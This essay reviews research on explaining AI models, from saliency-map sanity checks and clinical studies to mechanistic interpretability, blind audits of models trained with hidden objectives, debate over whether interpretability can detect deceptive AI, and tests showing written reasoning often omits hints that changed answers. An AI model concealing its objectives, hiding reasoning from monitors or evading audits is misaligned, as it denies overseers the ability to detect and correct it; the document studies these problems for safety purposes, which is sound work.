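LIME's weighted sum is a second model that stands in for the network. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, argue that stand-ins give doctors only "ersatz understanding". The network still makes the predictions, and the stand-in only approximates them. It cannot match them perfectly, or there would be no difference between the two models. Even when both give the same output, they may reach it in different ways. Suppose a COVID-19 network responds to whether a patient was lying in bed for the X-ray. If most of the bedridden patients were old, a stand-in could reproduce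 many of the diagnoses from patients' ages, although the network never used age.

They add that two nearly identical images can get very different explanations, and that a stand-in may mislead people investigating a mistake. They want regulators to ask for clinical trials instead of explanations. But for decisions such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines, they would use a readable model even if it were less accurate. They also allow that stand-ins may help researchers generate hypotheses.

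Andrés Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that people can understand an opaque network through approximations, just as scientists often understand the world through idealised models that are literally false. The frictionless theory of water leaving a tank supports his point, since engineers use it safely. But they can do so because they have measured how inaccurate it is. An approximate model of a network deserves similar trust once someone has measured its errors on the kinds of case that matter. A doctor who sees a LIME explanation usually has no such measurement.

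Errors in explanations are difficult to measure because nobody has the correct explanation to compare them with. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, propose checking whether one method gives consistent explanations in related cases and then whether different methods agree. They admit that several methods may agree and all be wrong. Researchers have therefore also tested explanation methods on networks they deliberately damaged or trained to have a known fault.

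### Tests of saliency maps

In an influential early test, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a saliency map that depends on that learning should change. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided backpropagation produced almost the same map even when every weight was random. With another method, integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible long after the map had stopped showing which pixels counted for the answer and which counted against it. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that marks the outlines in a picture without using any network.

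Later researchers disputed how much this test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when each image contained several objects and only one of them determined the answer. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that the test can favour maps that are merely noisy, and warns against using it as the only criterion. Passing is also weak evidence because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

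Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether explanation maps reveal when a network relies on a shortcut. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In the first version, a faint watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it was a useful clue. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it did not appear. The AUC of the first group of networks fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer distinguished dogs from cats, which shows that they had used it.

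All five mapping methods highlighted the watermark in all three groups of networks, including networks that had never seen a watermark during training. The maps mostly showed that a watermark stands out. Whether a test image had a watermark explained more than 45% of the variation in how strongly the maps highlighted that area, while whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3%.

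These results cast doubt on a famous 2019 demonstration, in which a map highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses and researchers concluded that the network relied on it. They may have been right, but one of the same methods would probably have highlighted the watermark even if the network had not relied on it. DeGrave and colleagues had better evidence about their COVID-19 networks because they swapped the markers between X-rays and measured the effect.

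*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) applied three tests to maps that highlight areas of medical images: whether the highlighted area overlapped with the abnormality more than chance would predict, whether it matched radiologists' outlines, and whether covering the highlighted patches changed the output. Every model that combined images with language failed at least one test, while classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three. Such results depend somewhat on how researchers run the tests. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study of breast MRI, lists the size of the patches and what replaces them among the choices that matter. A plain grey square is unlike anything in the training data, so the output may change because of the square rather than because of what it hides.

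The evidence for mammography is thin. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, reviewed 14 studies and found none that tested whether explanations help radiologists. In one benchmark, the brightest point of the explanation map fell inside the box that a radiologist had drawn around the lesion only 30% to 41% of the time, depending on the method. The maps may have been inaccurate, or they may have accurately shown that the network was relying on something other than the lesion. These problems need different remedies, and comparing the maps with a radiologist's box cannot distinguish them.

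### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped that explanations would reveal problems people had not anticipated. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested this in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They put a hospital's tag on hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, and trained networks to estimate age from the images. They counted a network as faulty if adding the tag to other X-rays moved more than 85% of them into the pre-puberty group.

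On tagged images, the maps usually highlighted the tag, but they also tended to do so for networks that ignored it. On untagged images, the maps did not clearly show when a network relied on the tag. When the clue was a blurred background instead of a tag, the maps were unreliable even for someone who knew what to look for.

The researchers then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who had not been told about possible shortcuts gave a faulty classifier a median score of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, which was a little more cautious but not a rejection. Among people who knew what to look for, the only group to reject the classifier, with a median of 2, had seen a measure of how much its output depended on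 named concepts, including the shortcut itself.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all, but there is still no agreed way to compare them. The 2022 experiment suggests that explanations are better for checking a suspected fault than for finding one nobody has suspected.

### Whether explanations help people notice errors

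A person using a model has to decide when to overrule it, and bad advice can be very hard to resist. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46%, and inexperienced readers' share fell from 80% to 20%. A good explanation might have alerted them to the errors.

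In 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians notice a model's errors. They asked 457 clinicians to diagnose the causes of acute respiratory failure. Without a model's advice, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a normal model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with maps that showed what had influenced the model. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 points. With maps, the loss was still 9.1 points, as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) also reports. The maps highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray, which should have been a warning, but the difference between 11.3 and 9.1 points could have been due to chance.

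*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern outside medicine. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with advice from a system that was right 75% of the time. Written explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. With or without explanations, people overrode wrong advice only about 38% to 40% of the time. Their decisions improved overall because the advice was usually right, not because they got better at recognising when it was wrong. With a less accurate system, the same tendency to agree would have helped less and might have done harm.

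The experimenters also showed some participants separate assessments based on the car's photographs and on its specifications. People relied on the advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the experimenters had designed the system to be no more accurate in those cases.

Other studies have mixed results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a saliency map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated explanations as more helpful than no explanation, but explanations did not change how often they relied on wrong advice. By contrast, *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* cites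 a study in which explanations made clinicians better overall at accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones.

A map or a written reason can help in some settings, but a hospital cannot assume that it will. An explanation changes how people use a model, so the hospital has to test it along with the rest of the system.

### Inside large language models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability hope to avoid the weaknesses of maps and stand-ins by studying the network's own parts. At each step, a language model's internal activity is a long list of numbers, and each number usually contributes to many unrelated computations. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the list as a combination of a few entries from a dictionary that may contain millions. Many of these entries, called features, respond to something recognisable.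 In 2024 researchers at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they held it at a high level, the model mentioned the bridge in almost any conversation.

In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features affect one another in the model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active and led to the answer "Austin". The researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". Their explanation passes Woodward's test well, because they predicted the effect of an intervention that left the wording of the question unchanged.

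Explanations of trained models are far from complete. Lindsey and colleagues said that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small part of what the model was doing. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI built a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they replaced the model's real activity with the dictionary's reconstruction of it, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The dictionary had left out something that affected performance, and nobody could identify what it was.

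Researchers can also disagree about how a network works. *Evaluating Explanations* describes two groups who studied the same small network and proposed incompatible mechanisms, though each had seemed valid. If this can happen with a network that performs one mathematical task, explanations of large models need strict checking too.

### Blind audits

One way to check whether internal tools are useful is to hide a fault in a model and ask other people to find it. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to do whatever the automated scorers in its training were supposed to favour, even when users would not want it. For instance, the model might add chocolate to a recipe where chocolate did not belong. Four teams who did not know about this objective then had three days to investigate the model.

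Three teams could examine the model's internal activity and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only send the model questions, and did not find it. This shows that access helps, but not how much the tools for examining internal activity contributed, because the successful teams also had the training data.

A larger study in 2026 found clearer differences between the tools. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench, a set of 56 language models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, and had an AI agent investigate them with different tools. Internal tools helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model in varied ways. Some tools produced good evidence when researchers tested them separately but did not help the agent. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so a high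 score on planted faults may not carry over to faults that arise by accident.

### Whether the method can become reliable

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that people should not deploy extremely capable AI systems without understanding them. He hoped for something like a brain scan that would reveal a model's tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to be able to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei saw a race between this research and the growing abilities of the models.

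Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied about ten days later in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He pointed out that current tools leave part of a model's activity unexplained, so a search that finds no sign of deception does not show that there is none. He thinks other methods have equally serious limits, and that interpretability is worth having as one safeguard among several. If an internal check and a behavioural test each miss one deceptive model in five, for unrelated reasons, together they miss one in 25. This would be a real improvement, but still far short of the reliability aviation requires.

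His team had already reported a disappointing result in March 2025: sparse autoencoders were worse than a simpler tool, a linear probe, at detecting harmful requests of kinds not seen in training. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers, with weights that researchers fit to labelled examples. The team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, in December 2025, that it was turning away from the goal of complete reverse engineering. It would instead choose practical problems on which it could measure progress, and try the simplest method first.

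This is close to Koen's account of how engineers work. It also changes what interpretability offers. A probe that detects harmful requests gives a useful warning, but it does not explain how the model arrives at its answer. People have to trust the probe based on its test results, as they would any other classifier. Amodei's goal is still more valuable to anyone who wants explanations to support guarantees, but the audits so far fall well short of it.

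### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now write out reasoning before they answer, but this text can be an incomplete explanation of the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether such reasoning was faithful by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. In cases where the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

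Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch in arithmetic. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one set of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the standard school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

A model's written reasoning can be useful evidence even if it is not a complete explanation. A hint about an easy question can affect the answer without appearing in the text, because using it requires no working out. When a task is so hard that the model has to write down intermediate steps, the text tends to reveal more. In December 2025 OpenAI researchers published tests of monitorability, which is how well an observer can predict properties of a model's behaviour from what it writes. Observers who read the reasoning generally did much better than observers who saw only actions and answers,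 and longer reasoning was usually more informative.

Monitorability can also decline. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. Apollo Research agreed to assess several claims for OpenAI, including that people would be able to detect the reasoning behind covert misbehaviour. A result for an earlier model offers little support for that claim about a later one, so developers have to measure monitorability again for each new model.

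### What an explanation must do to support a guarantee

Even researchers who want to use explanations in certification ask for proof that the explanations are good. Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026) warn in *Explainable AI* that explanations can create a false sense of understanding, and they want tests of whether explanations correspond to real causes. For a guarantee, an explanation has to meet three conditions.

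First, an explanation must be faithful to the model. The best evidence of this comes from interventions, such as swapping markers on X-rays or replacing a model's features for Texas, and a convincing heatmap is no substitute for them. Suppose researchers claim that the score from a model that reads scans depends on white specks and hardly at all on the brightness of the image. They can test this by darkening images without altering the specks, and then removing specks without altering the brightness.

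Second, the explanation must cover the behaviour that the guarantee is about. An account that correctly predicts the score for 95% of scans could still be wrong about every woman with breast implants, if they make up the other 5%. Claims that something will not happen are especially hard to establish. Researchers need only find one path through the network to show that the Texas features affect an answer, but to show that nothing in a model will cause it to deceive people, they would have to account for every path, or at least limit what the unexplained ones can do.

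Third, the explanation must predict results that nobody has yet seen. *Evaluating Explanations* distinguishes how well an explanation fits the data used to form it from how well it predicts later data, much like the difference between a training score and a held-out test score. A hospital could ask for a written prediction, for example that a new X-ray machine will change no score by more than two points. If 1,000 women have scans on both machines and no score changes by more than that, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that the prediction fails for fewer than three women in 1,000.

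A check of this kind supports an explanation only within the limits of testing, so it cannot by itself support a claim about a failure rate of one in a billion. A compact proof can support stronger claims, but so far such proofs exist only for very small networks.
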